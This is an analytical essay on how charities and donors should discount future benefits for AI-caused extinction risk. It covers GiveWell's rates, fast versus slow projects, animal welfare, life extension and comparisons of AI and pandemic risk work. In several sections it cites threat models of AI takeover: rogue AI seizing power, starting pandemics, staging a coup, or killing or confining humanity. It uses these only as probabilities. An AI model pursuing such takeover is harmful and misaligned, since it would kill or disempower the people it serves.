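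GiveWell does not appear to have changed the rate in 2025 or 2026, or to have taken a public position on when transformative AI will arrive. Its mid-year plans, in *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), mention neither. According to those plans, GiveWell now funds programmes that are at least 6 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, down from 8, because it expects to have more money. A programme that just met the old threshold could therefore lose a quarter of its estimated value and still qualify. That is a bigger reduction than most versions of the extinction discount would cause, and more than deworming would lose from a 5% rate.

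Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, is spending faster too. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, puts its commitments to GiveWell's recommendations at $4.5 billion over three years. Reid explains that Coefficient Giving expects many more donors soon, which would raise the cost of saving a life later, and that charities need time to grow before they can absorb larger sums. Neither reason concerns extinction. A funder worried about AI might well spend on the same schedule, so the schedule alone is weak evidence of what a funder believes.

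### What other organisations allow for

In a review commissioned by GiveWell, Kudymowa and Hu recommended raising the total discount rate to 4.3%, mainly because they expected incomes to grow slightly faster. They spent little time on the 1.4% and kept it with low confidence. Their main evidence for it was that other organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, use rates between 0.1% and 2.3% for existential risk.

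The 1.4% rate is in the middle of that range, but the organisations are measuring different things. The table shows the rates that Kudymowa and Hu collected and the share of value that a benefit 30 years away would keep at each rate.

| Organisation | Rate per year | What the rate covers | Value kept in year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoGive | 2.3% | nuclear weapons, geopolitical instability, pandemics, AI and other catastrophes | 51% |
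| GiveWell | 1.4% | any upheaval that stops the benefits | 66% |
| Happier Lives Institute, in one paper | 0.18% to 0.4% | global, regional and national catastrophes | 89% to 95% |
| Open Philanthropy | 0.225% | Ord's estimate of existential risk, for benefits more than 25 years away | 93% |
| CEARCH | 0.003% | existential risk | 99.9% |

The 0.1% at the bottom of the reviewers' range seems to be a separate allowance for general uncertainty made by CEARCH, a small research group. The 2.3% at the top is SoGive's figure for many kinds of catastrophe, most of which would leave many people alive. Open Philanthropy's rate is the closest to an extinction rate, but it is based on Ord's 1 in 6, which includes outcomes that people survive. Open Philanthropy also seems to have spread the 1 in 6 over about 80 years. Over Ord's 100 years, the annual rate would be 0.18%. These figures are only weak evidence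 for GiveWell's 1.4%, though they don't show that it is wrong for GiveWell's purpose.

GiveWell's choice of η (eta), which is unrelated to AI, could change its discount rate by more than most of these figures would. Economists use η for how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. GiveWell sets η at 1 when it values income, which treats a doubling as equally good for everyone, but at 1.59 when it calculates the allowance for rising incomes. Kudymowa and Hu write that allowance as (η − 1) × g, where g is the yearly growth in spending. With growth of 3%, the allowance is just under 1.8% if η is 1.59 and zero if η is 1. Using 1 for both would lower GiveWell's total rate from 4% to 2.3%. The wages in the deworming example would then be worth 55% more, a gain somewhat larger than the loss from the 7% rate. GiveWell knows about the inconsistency and accepts it for convenience.

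The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, published three evaluations of the review in January 2026. According to *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues, 2026), the evaluators generally approved of the review's coverage of the literature and of a zero rate for impatience, but disagreed with its treatment of η and of health. They also noted that GiveWell's 4% is equivalent to more than 7% on the scale that most other funders use, which makes it harder to compare GiveWell with them.

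GiveWell discounts percentage gains in income, while most funders discount sums of money, so their rates are not directly comparable. If incomes grow by 3% a year, a 10% pay rise is worth 3% more in dollars each year. GiveWell's 4% discount on percentage gains is then equivalent to a discount of about 7% on dollars. A foundation that discounts dollars at 5% therefore discounts the future less than GiveWell does, although its rate looks higher. The part of the rate that covers extinction needs no conversion, because a 1% chance that nobody is alive lowers the expected value of both dollars and percentage gains by 1%.

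Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a share of their income to charity, has to value donations that members will make decades from now. A forum user called Phib asked whether it allowed for existential risk, perhaps by taking a sixth off the value of some lifetime pledges, in line with Ord's estimate of 1 in 6. A member of its research team replied that it discounts future donations by 3.5% a year as its best guess and 5% as a conservative figure, based on the British government's Green Book, a guide to appraising public spending. He added that Ord's estimate comes to only about 0.2% a year.

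Reducing the value of future donations by a sixth would be too much. If a donor gives the same amount every year for 40 years, Ord's one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe this century removes about 3.6% of the total, because most of the money arrives long before the century ends. The 3.5% annual discount rate removes 47%. Giving What We Can considered changes in the cost-effectiveness of charities more important than extinction, and on Ord's numbers that seems right. Phib still felt that the equation failed to capture how much an existential catastrophe would matter. That is correct, because the equation counts only the donations that would be lost.

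### Fast and slow projects

Some donors decide when to give without choosing a discount rate. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, ScienceMon (2025), a biologist who has taken the Giving What We Can pledge, considers two extreme outcomes. If superintelligence arrives soon and goes badly, there will be nobody left to help in 2040. If it goes well, people will need little help by then. Both outcomes are reasons to give to global health now. For a charity that saves children, the good outcome is the stronger reason, because extinction would also cut short the lives the charity saves today.

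Tristan Cook modeled the same choice in 2022, in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. In the model, fast projects, such as pain relief, help immediately but have little lasting effect. Slow projects, such as schooling or an animal welfare law, start helping in the first year and continue for many more.

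The model finds the yearly spending on fast and slow projects that does the most good in total. The donor enters the interest on unspent money, how quickly each kind of project runs out of good opportunities, how their first-year benefits compare, and how fast the benefits of slow projects fade. The donor also enters a forecast for AGI, a discount for everything else that could go wrong, and the chance of getting one year's warning before AGI arrives. Each year's spending on slow projects adds to a stock of continuing benefits, part of which fades every year. If a warning comes, the donor puts all the remaining money into fast projects.

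Cook gives two examples that differ only in when AGI is expected. In both, the best fast project does five times as much good in its first year as the best slow one, but only a quarter as much in the long run. Money earns 5%, the discount for other risks is 3%, and there is a 50% chance of a warning. In the first example, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2061. In the second, those dates are 2030 and 2040, and the donor spends more on fast projects as a result.

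In a simplified example, the fast project produces 5 units of benefit at once, while the slow project produces 1 unit in its first year and 5% less each year after that, for a total of 20. The 3% discount lowers that total to 12.7. Adding a constant yearly chance that AGI arrives and ends the benefits lowers it further. The slow project is worth 8.8 if AGI has an even chance of arriving within 18 years, as in Cook's later forecast, and 6.5 if it has an even chance of arriving within eight.

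The slow project therefore beats the fast one's 5 units in both cases, so the first dollar should go to it. But its lead shrinks, so fast projects become the better choice sooner as the best slow opportunities run out. Fast projects are better from the first dollar only if AGI has at least an even chance of arriving within about five years.

All these losses depend on the assumption that slow benefits end when AGI arrives, either because everyone is dead or because nobody is short of anything. If AGI ended those benefits only by killing everyone, and had a 10% chance of doing so, the slow project would be worth 12.1, only slightly less than the 12.7 it would be worth if AGI never came.

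Cook offers the model as an illustration and warns that it is sensitive to its inputs. One useful suggestion from it is that funders might prepare ways to spend a lot of money quickly in case they get a warning. If the warning were that extinction was a year away, the choice of project would matter a great deal, because pain relief would still provide all the benefit donors expected, while a bednet that saved a child's life would give her only one more year.

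### Science

The benefits of scientific research usually come late, so a high yearly discount greatly reduces their estimated value. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024), by a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Clancy discounts later benefits by a yearly chance that the world leaves its present regime, after which the historical record of how science affects incomes and health is no longer a guide. Transformative AI or extinction would end that regime. This chance enters the expected value calculation in the same way as the hazard rate h. If it were 2% a year, a discovery that first proved useful in 20 years would keep 67% of its value.

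Whether the figure of 70 is large enough to withstand a further discount depends on the alternative use of the money. If doubling a person's income is equally good whatever they earn, a dollar does 70 times as much good for someone living on about $700 a year as for someone on $50,000. By that measure, science is roughly level with giving cash to very poor people, and an extra 10% discount would put it behind. The discount would have to be nearly 99% to make science worse than giving the dollar to the person on $50,000.

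Most of Clancy's report addresses a different worry, that science could itself make catastrophe more likely. Advances in biology may soon let small groups engineer viruses far deadlier than natural ones. If these viruses could kill only part of the population, the benefits of science would still outweigh the harms as long as the viruses raised yearly mortality by less than about 0.15%. Both groups in the 2022 tournament expected a much smaller increase.

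Once we allow for the possible end of civilisation, whether speeding up science is worthwhile depends on which forecasters are right. Clancy calculates that subject experts' estimate of the yearly extinction risk is 140 times superforecasters'. In one version of his model, the experts' figures make faster science a bad bet if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. On the superforecasters' figures, which he leans towards, the future would have to be worth vastly more than that.

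AI complicates the case for speeding up science in a way that a discount rate cannot capture. Clancy imagines AI companies developing defences against engineered viruses largely apart from universities. In that scenario, a donor who sped up academic biology would make such viruses possible sooner without speeding up the defences.

### Animal welfare

Several animal welfare donors and advocates said in 2026 that they had switched to projects with quicker results because they expected transformative AI soon. Animal welfare projects vary widely in how soon they help. Equipment that stuns shrimp before slaughter reduces suffering as soon as it is used, whereas research into the welfare of wild animals may take 15 years or more to have any effect.

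Some advocates divide the future into the years before the AI transition, which they expect in perhaps three to 15 years, and the years after it. On this view, the worst projects are too slow to produce results before the transition and too tied to today's world to matter afterwards. These advocates favour work that produces results quickly, and building the movement's influence and skills so that it can act when the situation is clearer.

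Others doubt that AI should settle the matter, because slow projects were already fragile. Research on wild animals is useful only if funding continues, politics stays stable, democratic institutions keep working, governments still care about the environment and people still shape the natural world. If each of these conditions had a 3% chance of failing in any year, independently of the others, all five would last 15 years only 10% of the time, even without considering AI. And if shrimp stunning is not much worse than the slow projects to begin with, a donor might choose it regardless of AI.

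The sceptics make an arithmetic error, though. They say that few people put the chance of the world staying much the same for ten years below 10%, so a slow project is still better if it is more than five times as valuable as a quick one. By the break-even rule, a 10% chance requires a project ten times as valuable, and five times is enough only if the chance is 20%. A donor who followed the fivefold rule at 10% might choose a slow project worth six times as much as the quick one, and get 0.6 of the quick one's value in expectation. Five would be right if the quick project also had only a 50% chance of succeeding in time, since 0.5/0.1 is 5, but the sceptics don't assume that.

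The sceptics guess that AI favours quick projects by a factor of three or four, which implies a 25% to 33% chance that the world a slow project depends on will survive. Nearly all of that loss comes from washing out rather than extinction. With only a 10% chance of extinction within the decade, a slow project would need to be just 1.11 times as good as a quick one to match it.

These donors may not decide by expected value. They may turn down a 5% chance of an enormous benefit, even when it has the higher expected value, because their money would almost certainly achieve nothing. Large funders have a reason to accept such odds. If wild animal research lost all its funding, the field might close down and be hard to restart, so a small grant to keep it going could be worthwhile even if there were only a 10% chance that the work would still be relevant in 20 years.

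### AI researchers' own retirement savings

AI safety researchers face a similar calculation with their own money. In November 2026 Business Insider asked six of them about their savings, and Mint summarised the answers. Some had stopped saving, but not those who gave the highest chances of catastrophe.

Nate Soares, who sees a more than 50% chance of extinction within the next decade, has not paid into his retirement account since he left Google about ten years ago. Zvi Mowshowitz, founder of the policy non-profit Balsa Research, puts the chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime at roughly 70%, much of it in the next two to 20 years. He still plans for retirement, partly for his family's peace of mind. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the chance at 99.9% over the next century unless humanity changes course. He also saves, because he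 says even a small possibility of survival makes financial security important.

Saving for old age can make sense even at Yampolskiy's 99.9% chance of extinction this century. Spread evenly over the century, that is a risk of 6.7% a year, which leaves a 25% chance of being alive in 20 years. A dollar invested at 5% above inflation would have grown to $2.65 by then, so its expected value is about 66 cents. Saving it makes sense if he would need the money one and a half times as much in old age as he does now, and someone with no other income would need it far more than that. This argument doesn't apply to a charity deciding when to help strangers, because the charity has no old age to save for.

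Some of the others gave reasons that had little to do with their own survival. Adam Gleave, who runs the research non-profit FAR.AI, estimates a 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over the next several decades, but he is saving more than before because superintelligent AI might leave him without a job. Andreas Kirsch, formerly of Google DeepMind, considers extinction possible but preventable and has kept the same conservative investments. David Krueger of the non-profit Evitable thinks extinction is more likely than not, potentially within five years, and says the prospect of losing control of AI has already shaped major decisions in his life and work.

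## Which benefits extinction would cancel

Adam Gleave's extra savings would help him if AI took his job, but not if it killed him. The value of charitable projects depends just as much on what AI does, so the right probability to use varies with the benefit.

Four events need separate probabilities: transformative AI arrives; AI takes power from humans, who live on under its control; civilisation collapses, so that governments, trade and hospitals fail but some people survive; and humanity dies out. The table gives a rough judgment of how each event would affect the benefits of some common projects.

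| Project | Transformative AI arrives | AI rules the survivors | Civilisation collapses | Humanity dies out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deworming, for adult wages | ends them once AI upends wages | probably ends them | ends most of them | ends them |
| Saving a child's life | may lengthen her life | depends on how AI treats her | may cut her life short | ends them |
| Tuberculosis vaccine | ends them if AI finds a cure | depends on AI | ends them if nobody can make it | ends them |
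| Basic science | ends them if AI would have made the discovery anyway | ends most of them | delays them | ends them |
| Cutting carbon emissions | shrinks them if AI makes carbon removal cheap | mostly leaves them | mostly leaves them | ends them for people |
| Law against hen cages | ends them if farming changes | probably ends them | ends them | ends them, along with the farms |

Only the last column calls for the extinction discount, and the chance of extinction can be far lower than the chance that transformative AI arrives. Suppose the foundation's director thinks transformative AI has an 80% chance of arriving before the vaccine does, and a 20% chance of seizing power if it arrives. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that about a quarter of takeovers would lead to extinction. The chance of extinction is then 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 4%, which lowers the number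 of lives the vaccine is expected to save from 10,000 to 9,600. If the director used the 80% by mistake, the number would fall to 2,000. The proposals to raise GiveWell's rate relied on arrival dates in this way, but that makes sense only for benefits that the arrival of transformative AI would itself end.

In another 12% of cases, AI takes over but there are still people to vaccinate. Extinction and takeover together remove between 4% and 16% of the vaccine's value. In the 64% of cases where AI arrives and people keep control, it might cure tuberculosis first, but the cure would still have to reach patients. The economist Tyler Cowen, writing in the Taipei Times, expects countries that cannot always afford clean water to have trouble affording advanced AI too.

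The guess of a quarter depends mainly on whether an AI that had seized power would care about people at all. Redwood Research reasons that an indifferent AI would kill everyone, probably as a side effect of covering the Earth with industry. Sparing people would take well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so even a slight concern for them might be enough. The chance of at least that much concern is about 85% in the notes, but one reader who accepted the framework put it at no more than 10% to 15%. On that reader's estimate, extinction would follow at least 85% of takeovers, and the director's 4% would become about 14%. Even then, a later project would need to be only 1.16 times as good as an early one to make up for the risk, compared with 1.04 times at 4%.

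Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, disagrees for another reason. He expects people to fight back against a takeover, so he thinks it would probably kill either relatively few people or everyone.

A child can also die in a catastrophe that humanity survives. Redwood Research expects a takeover to kill about half of the people alive at the time, on average. With the director's 16% chance of takeover, a child saved today has an 8% chance of dying in one, which is twice the chance of extinction. Someone estimating the value of bednets should use the 8% figure. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) groups events that kill all humans with events that kill almost all of them. That grouping suits bednets, because the child is very unlikely to be among the few survivors.

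### A life that might last a thousand years

If there is a 50% risk that AI kills everyone in year 10, a child who would otherwise live another 60 years can expect to live another 35 (10 + 0.5 × 50).

Now suppose that AI might also transform medicine. If humanity survives, she has a 20% chance of living another 1,000 years from today instead of 60. Her expected years become

10 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 990) = 129.

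The danger cuts her expected years of life by 25, and the possibility of a much longer life adds 94. Even a 5.3% chance of the longer life would bring the total back to 60. But most of the 129 expected years come from an outcome with only a one-in-ten chance, and the most likely single outcome is still that she dies in ten years.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses a similar calculation to ask whether people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. That gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching the system has a probability x of killing everyone at once, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 if x is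 below 97%. If AI adds only 20 years to the average life, the limit drops to 33%.

Bednet donors can count a possible longer life as part of what a net provides without agreeing that a 97% risk is worth taking. They are not choosing whether to launch anything, and they can still wish that the danger did not exist.

It is harder to say how much the extra centuries are worth. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, which suggests that they value each further year somewhat less than the last. He represents this with a figure from health economics that makes the value of a life of L years proportional to L^0.74. He also considers a 3% yearly discount for impatience, and a "full cup" view on which living far beyond 70 adds little. Each assumption changes the child's prospects as follows:

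| How later years count | 60 years, with no AI risk | 50% risk in year 10, with a 20% chance of 1,000 years for survivors |
|---|---|---|
| All equally | 60 | 129 |
| Each further year counts a little less | 60 | as good as 89 certain years |
| 3% less for each year of waiting | 28, after discounting | 19, after discounting |
| Nothing after the normal 60 | 60 | 35 |

The optimistic result holds under the second assumption but not under the last two. Discounted at 3% a year, a thousand years are worth only 33, compared with 28 for a normal life, so they cannot make up for a 50% chance of early death. Bostrom rejects the full-cup view, arguing that old age seems to offer little because it now brings illness and loneliness, which better medicine might prevent. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining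 year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but not of how much a 600th year would be worth to anyone.

The 20% also has to be this particular child's chance of getting the treatment. Bednets mostly go to children in poor countries, and a therapy might reach rich countries decades earlier. If only half of those who would otherwise have benefited got it, her expected years would fall from 129 to 82. Her youth helps, because she could wait half a century after the danger for the treatment, while a 60-year-old might need it within a decade or two.

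Averages also don't show who loses. The child's average of 129 years would be the same if it were certain that half of all children would die in year 10 and a tenth would live for a thousand years. Many people would find it monstrous to impose that outcome on a population, even if each child faced the same odds beforehand.

Longer lives weaken the case for saving children now rather than after the danger. A child saved just after the danger could expect 0.5 × (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 1,000), or 124 years, almost as many as the 129 for a child saved now. Without life extension, the child saved after the danger could expect 30 years and the child saved now 35.

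Cowen more modestly assumes that AI might help people live ten years longer. This makes it more valuable to prevent permanent harm in childhood, such as brain damage from lead, because the child benefits for as long as she lives. For a child with 60 years left, ten more would make up for an extinction risk of up to one in six in year 10. Reversible problems become less urgent. If AI halves the cost of fixing one within ten years, a donor who waits can fix twice as much, so waiting is better unless the risk of extinction in the meantime is above 50%. This comparison ignores the harm people suffer while the donor waits, which for many problems would be the main objection to waiting.

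### Animals

Human extinction would end factory farming, because nobody would be left to run the farms. Suppose a law cuts the suffering of a country's caged hens from 100 units a year to 50. After extinction, the law would prevent no suffering, since there would be no caged hens with or without it. The law's later benefits therefore need the same extinction discount as the vaccine's, but extinction would also end the harm that the law addresses. If the hens' lives contain more suffering than pleasure, extinction would benefit hens more than the law does.

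This last point matters only for judging how bad human extinction would be overall, so a donor choosing between two laws about hens can ignore it.

For most animal welfare reforms, extinction is a smaller worry than the other ways AI could transform the world. *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (Lizka and Ben_West, 2025) advises advocates to give almost no weight to what a reform achieves after that transformation, unless they have a specific reason to expect the reform to last. If a powerful AI staged a coup, for example, it would wipe out every corporate pledge, even if it hurt nobody. The charity Anima International asked for the review, which took about three days, and Lizka and Ben_West describe their conclusions as best guesses.

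The original forecast of how long companies' pledges to Anima in Poland would stay relevant had a median of 37 years, and a version that allows for AI had a median of nine. A median of nine years corresponds to a constant yearly risk of about 7.4% that a pledge stops being relevant, which is seven times the extinction risk in Hubinger's minimum estimate. Donors who disagree about how fast to discount such pledges therefore disagree mainly about how soon the world will change.

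Lewis Bollard, who funds farm animal work, objected to discounting the later effects to nearly nothing. He described six possible versions of 2050 and asked whether McDonald's would still be keeping its promise to buy cage-free eggs in each. In three, the promise no longer matters because there are no physical humans, people eat entirely different food, or they no longer want McDonald's. In the other three, it could still hold because McDonald's survives the upheaval, AI turns out to be more like the internet, or advanced AI never comes. Bollard did not think the first three were obviously more likely. If all six were equally likely, the promise would keep half its value.

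Ben West replied that a 40% rise in egg prices is already enough for companies to feel justified in dropping such pledges, and that an upended world order would be a better excuse. That seems right about voluntary promises, but it is a weaker argument against laws, which he and Lizka think could last in some cases. The US Department of Agriculture is instructed to buy surplus farm products, and a similar rule could keep farms profitable even if nobody ate meat. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* quotes a worry that a European ban on cultivated meat could last for decades. Stopping such laws might therefore have a longer-lasting effect than winning pledges from companies.

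The review expects farmed animals to become obsolete, as oxen did when tractors arrived. Wild animals seem more likely to remain, because people are fond of nature. But in *AGI & Animals*, an online debate held in March 2026, Aidan Kankyoku thought people who settled other planets would be more likely to take factory farms than wildlife. Tristan Katz replied that they would probably bring ecosystems too, including wild animals.

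The effect of human extinction on wild animals depends on its cause. A virus that killed only humans would leave wild animals with more land and no insecticides. *Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored* suggests comparing such a world with the present one, but whether that world would be better depends on whether most wild animals have lives worth living, which is disputed. AI could instead kill nearly everything except humans. Redwood Research describes an AI that boils the oceans while keeping people alive in shelters.

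The value of a project for wild animals depends on the probability that the animals survive. If the project relies on people, its value also depends on the probability that they survive. Research on wild animal welfare, for example, helps only if somebody acts on it. But if a project permanently rids deer of a parasite, the deer will go on benefiting after the last human has died.

### Whose lives count, and whether they will be good

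The vaccine's value also depends on whether future people count. A total view adds up the well-being of everyone who will ever live. A person-affecting view, in the form that Bostrom uses, counts only people who already exist. Most of the children whom the vaccine would save in 30 years have not been born, so on this view it is worth very little even if AI is harmless, and an extinction discount has little value left to reduce. A bednet for a child who is alive now keeps its full value on this view.

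The two views disagree far more about how bad extinction would be. If the 8 billion people alive today live another 40 years each, they have about 320 billion years of life left in total. *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew, 2022) considers a future in which 10 billion people are alive at any time for a billion years, which is about 30 million times as much life.

The person-affecting and total views also differ on whether collapse is nearly as bad as extinction. Pettigrew discusses Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. On the person-affecting view, only existing people count, so the two wars are almost equally bad. On the total view, survivors of the first war might restore the population within a thousand years, in which case just under 8,000 billion years of life would be lost. The second war would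 destroy over a million times more. A donor who holds the person-affecting view should therefore care almost as much about collapse as about extinction, while one who holds the total view should care mainly about whether anyone survives to rebuild.

Some philosophers think that extinction need not be bad overall. Da Silva argues that large enough gains for the present generation could outweigh the loss of future lives. On Pettigrew's figures, those gains would have to be worth about 30 million times as much as all the life that generation has left, so the argument is plausible only if the future we would lose is much shorter or much less happy than those figures assume. Handfield argues in *A good exit* that the strongest reasons for continuing the species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations, and expects impartial reasons to eventually favour ending it.

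A long future could also be miserable. Pettigrew imagines four futures and gives each a value in years of extremely happy life.

| Future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in a million | 10^19 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | nearly certain | 10^13 |
| Extinction within a century | 1 in 1,000 | 10^6 |
| Long and miserable | 1 in a billion | −10^19 |

A donation to secure humanity's future slightly raises the chance of the happy future, and raises the chance of the miserable one by a third as much. On ordinary expected value, the donation is clearly good. Pettigrew then replaces expected value with a risk-averse rule, which gives more weight to the worst outcomes and less to the best. At the level of risk aversion he uses, a birdwatcher would be about as happy with a guaranteed 35 new species as with an even chance of seeing 100 or none.

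That is fairly mild, but it reverses the result. The happy future is so improbable that an increase in its chance counts for only about 0.0015 times its ordinary weight, while an increase in the chance of the miserable future counts for 1.5 times. The gain is three times as likely as the loss, but it counts for a thousandth as much. By this rule, hastening a painless extinction would be better than preventing it. Counting animals too doesn't remove the problem, since people might go on mistreating them for as long as humanity lasts.

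Pettigrew does not claim to have proved the conclusion, which looks more like a reason to doubt the rule. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, show that it would not follow even for a very cautious person. However cautious someone is, it is better to reduce the chance of a miserable future by making good futures more likely than by making extinction more likely. A donor who fears a terrible future can work against permanent tyranny or factory farming, which would also help people and animals alive today. Trying to end humanity would probably involve violence and might cause the misery it was meant to prevent.

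None of this changes the extinction discount. Optimists and pessimists about the next billion years should apply the same discount to a vaccine due in 30 years, but they will disagree about how much to spend on preventing extinction.

### Work that lowers the risk from AI

Work on peace, political institutions or defences against pandemics might lower the chance of AI-caused extinction. Jackson Wagner, in a reply to ScienceMon, suggests easing international tensions so that countries do not go to war over who gets to deploy superintelligence, which could also prevent ordinary wars. Bostrom warns that systems just short of human-level AI could spread the ability to make biological weapons or help set off a major war. If so, such work would be more valuable in the years before the main danger.

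Even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction can be worth more than the whole extinction discount. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone in year 10. If it did, people alive today would lose about 30 years each, or 240 billion years in all. Lowering the chance to 19.99% would save an expected 24 million years of life.

The same 20% risk lowers the tuberculosis vaccine's expected benefit by only 120,000 years of life, to 480,000. A peace programme with the same direct benefits and this small effect on p would gain 200 times as much as the discount removes. A cut in p of one in two million would cancel the discount.

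These figures count only people alive today. On a total view, the numbers become much larger. In Pettigrew's example, a donation that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million billion adds around 9,000 expected years of life, compared with 630 from the same sum spent on bednets. That result depends on the assumption, which Thorstad disputes, that humanity will last another billion years if it avoids this one danger.

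Nobody could observe a fall from 20% to 19.99%, and almost any project that influences politics or education could claim one. So a donor should ask for evidence for each step by which the project is supposed to work. Suppose a fifth of the 20% risk, or four percentage points, comes from rival states racing to build AI. To lower the total to 19.99%, the peace programme would have to remove one four-hundredth of those four points. A single round of unofficial talks could plausibly do so only if it changed a decision, such as whether a government lets foreign inspectors into its data centres. The donor could look at earlier arms talks to see how often that happens. The donor would also need some reason to think that a slower race would make the resulting AI safer.

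The same breakdown applies to pandemic defences. Redwood Research thinks that rogue AIs might start a pandemic while trying to seize power. For takeovers in which later industrial growth would not kill everyone, it gives a 5% chance that the struggle itself would. If the chance of a takeover is 16%, the struggle accounts for about 0.7 percentage points of extinction risk. Better defences would have to prevent about one in 70 of those extinctions to lower p by 0.01 points. They might do that if pandemics were the main weapon, but they would achieve much less if an AI whose virus failed could try something else, or if it won anyway and its factories later made the planet uninhabitable. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much either kind of work lowers the risk from AI.

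The donor also has to know whether a programme would lower p or raise it. Bostrom lists ways that an international agreement to pause AI could backfire. For example, states might cheat by moving the work into secret programmes, and accusations of cheating might start conflicts. If a peace programme had a 60% chance of lowering p by 0.01 points and a 40% chance of raising it by as much, its expected effect would fall from 24 million years of life to 4.8 million. At 51% and 49%, it would be 480,000, the same as the vaccine's after its discount. Hardly anyone can tell a 51% chance from a 49% chance in international politics, so the donor may not be able to tell whether the programme is better than the vaccine.

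When assessing similar claims about animals, Lizka and Ben_West sensibly ignore distant effects unless somebody can give a concrete reason to expect them to be good. Some peace and biosecurity projects could pass that test. But if most of a project's estimated value comes from making AI less dangerous, the donor should compare it with work aimed directly at AI safety, which may reduce p by more for the same money.

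## Reducing one extinction risk while another remains

Donors who want to prevent extinction can fund work on risks other than AI. Engineered pandemics might also kill everyone, and some donors find that danger easier to understand and act on. But AI could still cause extinction after such a pandemic had been prevented, and this possibility lowers the value of preventing it.

Let p be the probability that AI causes extinction and q the probability that a pandemic does. Assume for now that the two risks are independent. The future is worth V if humanity survives both and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is (1 − p)(1 − q)V. If p is 50% and q is 10%, humanity has a 45% chance (0.5 × 0.9) of reaching that future.

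Removing the pandemic risk would raise the chance of survival from 45% to 50%, a gain of 5% of V. In general, this gain is (1 − p)qV, the pandemic risk times the chance of surviving AI times V. Removing the AI risk instead would raise the chance of survival from 45% to 90%, a gain of (1 − q)pV, or 45% of V. Removing both risks would make survival certain and gain 55% of V, more than the 50% total of the separate gains.

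The extra 5%, pqV, comes from the cases in which both dangers would have been fatal. Removing only one danger achieves nothing in those cases, because the other still kills everyone, so neither separate gain includes them.

Work on each risk therefore makes work on the other more valuable. If AI safety researchers cut p from 50% to 25%, removing the pandemic risk would gain 7.5% of V instead of 5%. But donors can afford only small reductions, so they can mostly ignore this interaction. Cutting each risk by a hundredth of its size would gain 0.45% of V from AI and 0.05% from pandemics, and the interaction would add another 0.0005%.

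### AI work compared with pandemic work

Suppose one project would cut the AI risk by a fraction f, and another would cut the pandemic risk by the same fraction. The first gains f × p(1 − q)V and the second gains f × q(1 − p)V. Dividing one by the other gives

[p/(1 − p)] ÷ [q/(1 − q)],

which is the ratio of the two odds. A 50% risk has odds of 1 to 1, and a 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9. If q is 3%, the AI project is worth about 3.6 times as much as the pandemic project when p is 10%, and 32 times as much when p is 50%. Simply dividing p by q would give 3.3 and 17. The 17 is too low by almost half because it ignores the chance that AI kills the people whom the pandemic project saves.

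The correction is small at moderate risks. Using Ord's estimates of 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 30 for pandemics, the ratio of odds is 3.2 and the ratio of probabilities is 3. His estimates are far too rough for that difference to matter.

Equal proportional cuts are also only one way to compare the projects. The table shows the ratio of the AI project's value to the other project's under three assumptions about what the same money achieves, with q at 3%.

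| Risk from AI | Each risk falls by the same fraction | Each risk falls by one percentage point | The odds of each fall by the same small fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 32 | 1.9 | 17 |
| 90% | 291 | 9.7 | 30 |

The first assumption seems to overstate the value of AI work when p is very high. A 90% risk would probably mean that nobody knew how to control advanced AI and that companies were building it anyway. Removing a hundredth of that risk could be far harder than removing a hundredth of a 3% risk. One simple way to allow for this, used in the last column, is to assume that a project lowers the odds by 1%. A 3% risk then falls by nearly a hundredth of its size, while a 90% risk falls by only a thousandth. AI work is still worth 30 times as much, rather than 291 times. If no affordable project would reduce a danger at all, work on it is worth nothing, however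 large p is.

Cost matters just as much. At p = 50%, if removing a tenth of the pandemic risk costs $1 million, AI work is the better choice only if removing a tenth of the AI risk costs less than about $32 million. The better choice also depends on how much others already spend on each risk, since the first people to work on a problem usually find the cheapest improvements.

*A critique of The Precipice* objects that Ord estimates the probabilities of the risks at length but hardly tries to estimate how easily people could lower them. It quotes his rule for people who cannot tell which risks are easier to reduce, which is to divide the world's resources in proportion to each risk's contribution to the total. If a risk's contribution is the amount by which the total would fall without it, a 50% risk from AI and a 3% risk from something else would mean giving AI 97% of the money, about 32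 times as much as the other risk. The objection seems fair, because the rule is useful only until somebody finds out what the projects cost, and costs in two such different fields could easily differ by a factor of 32.

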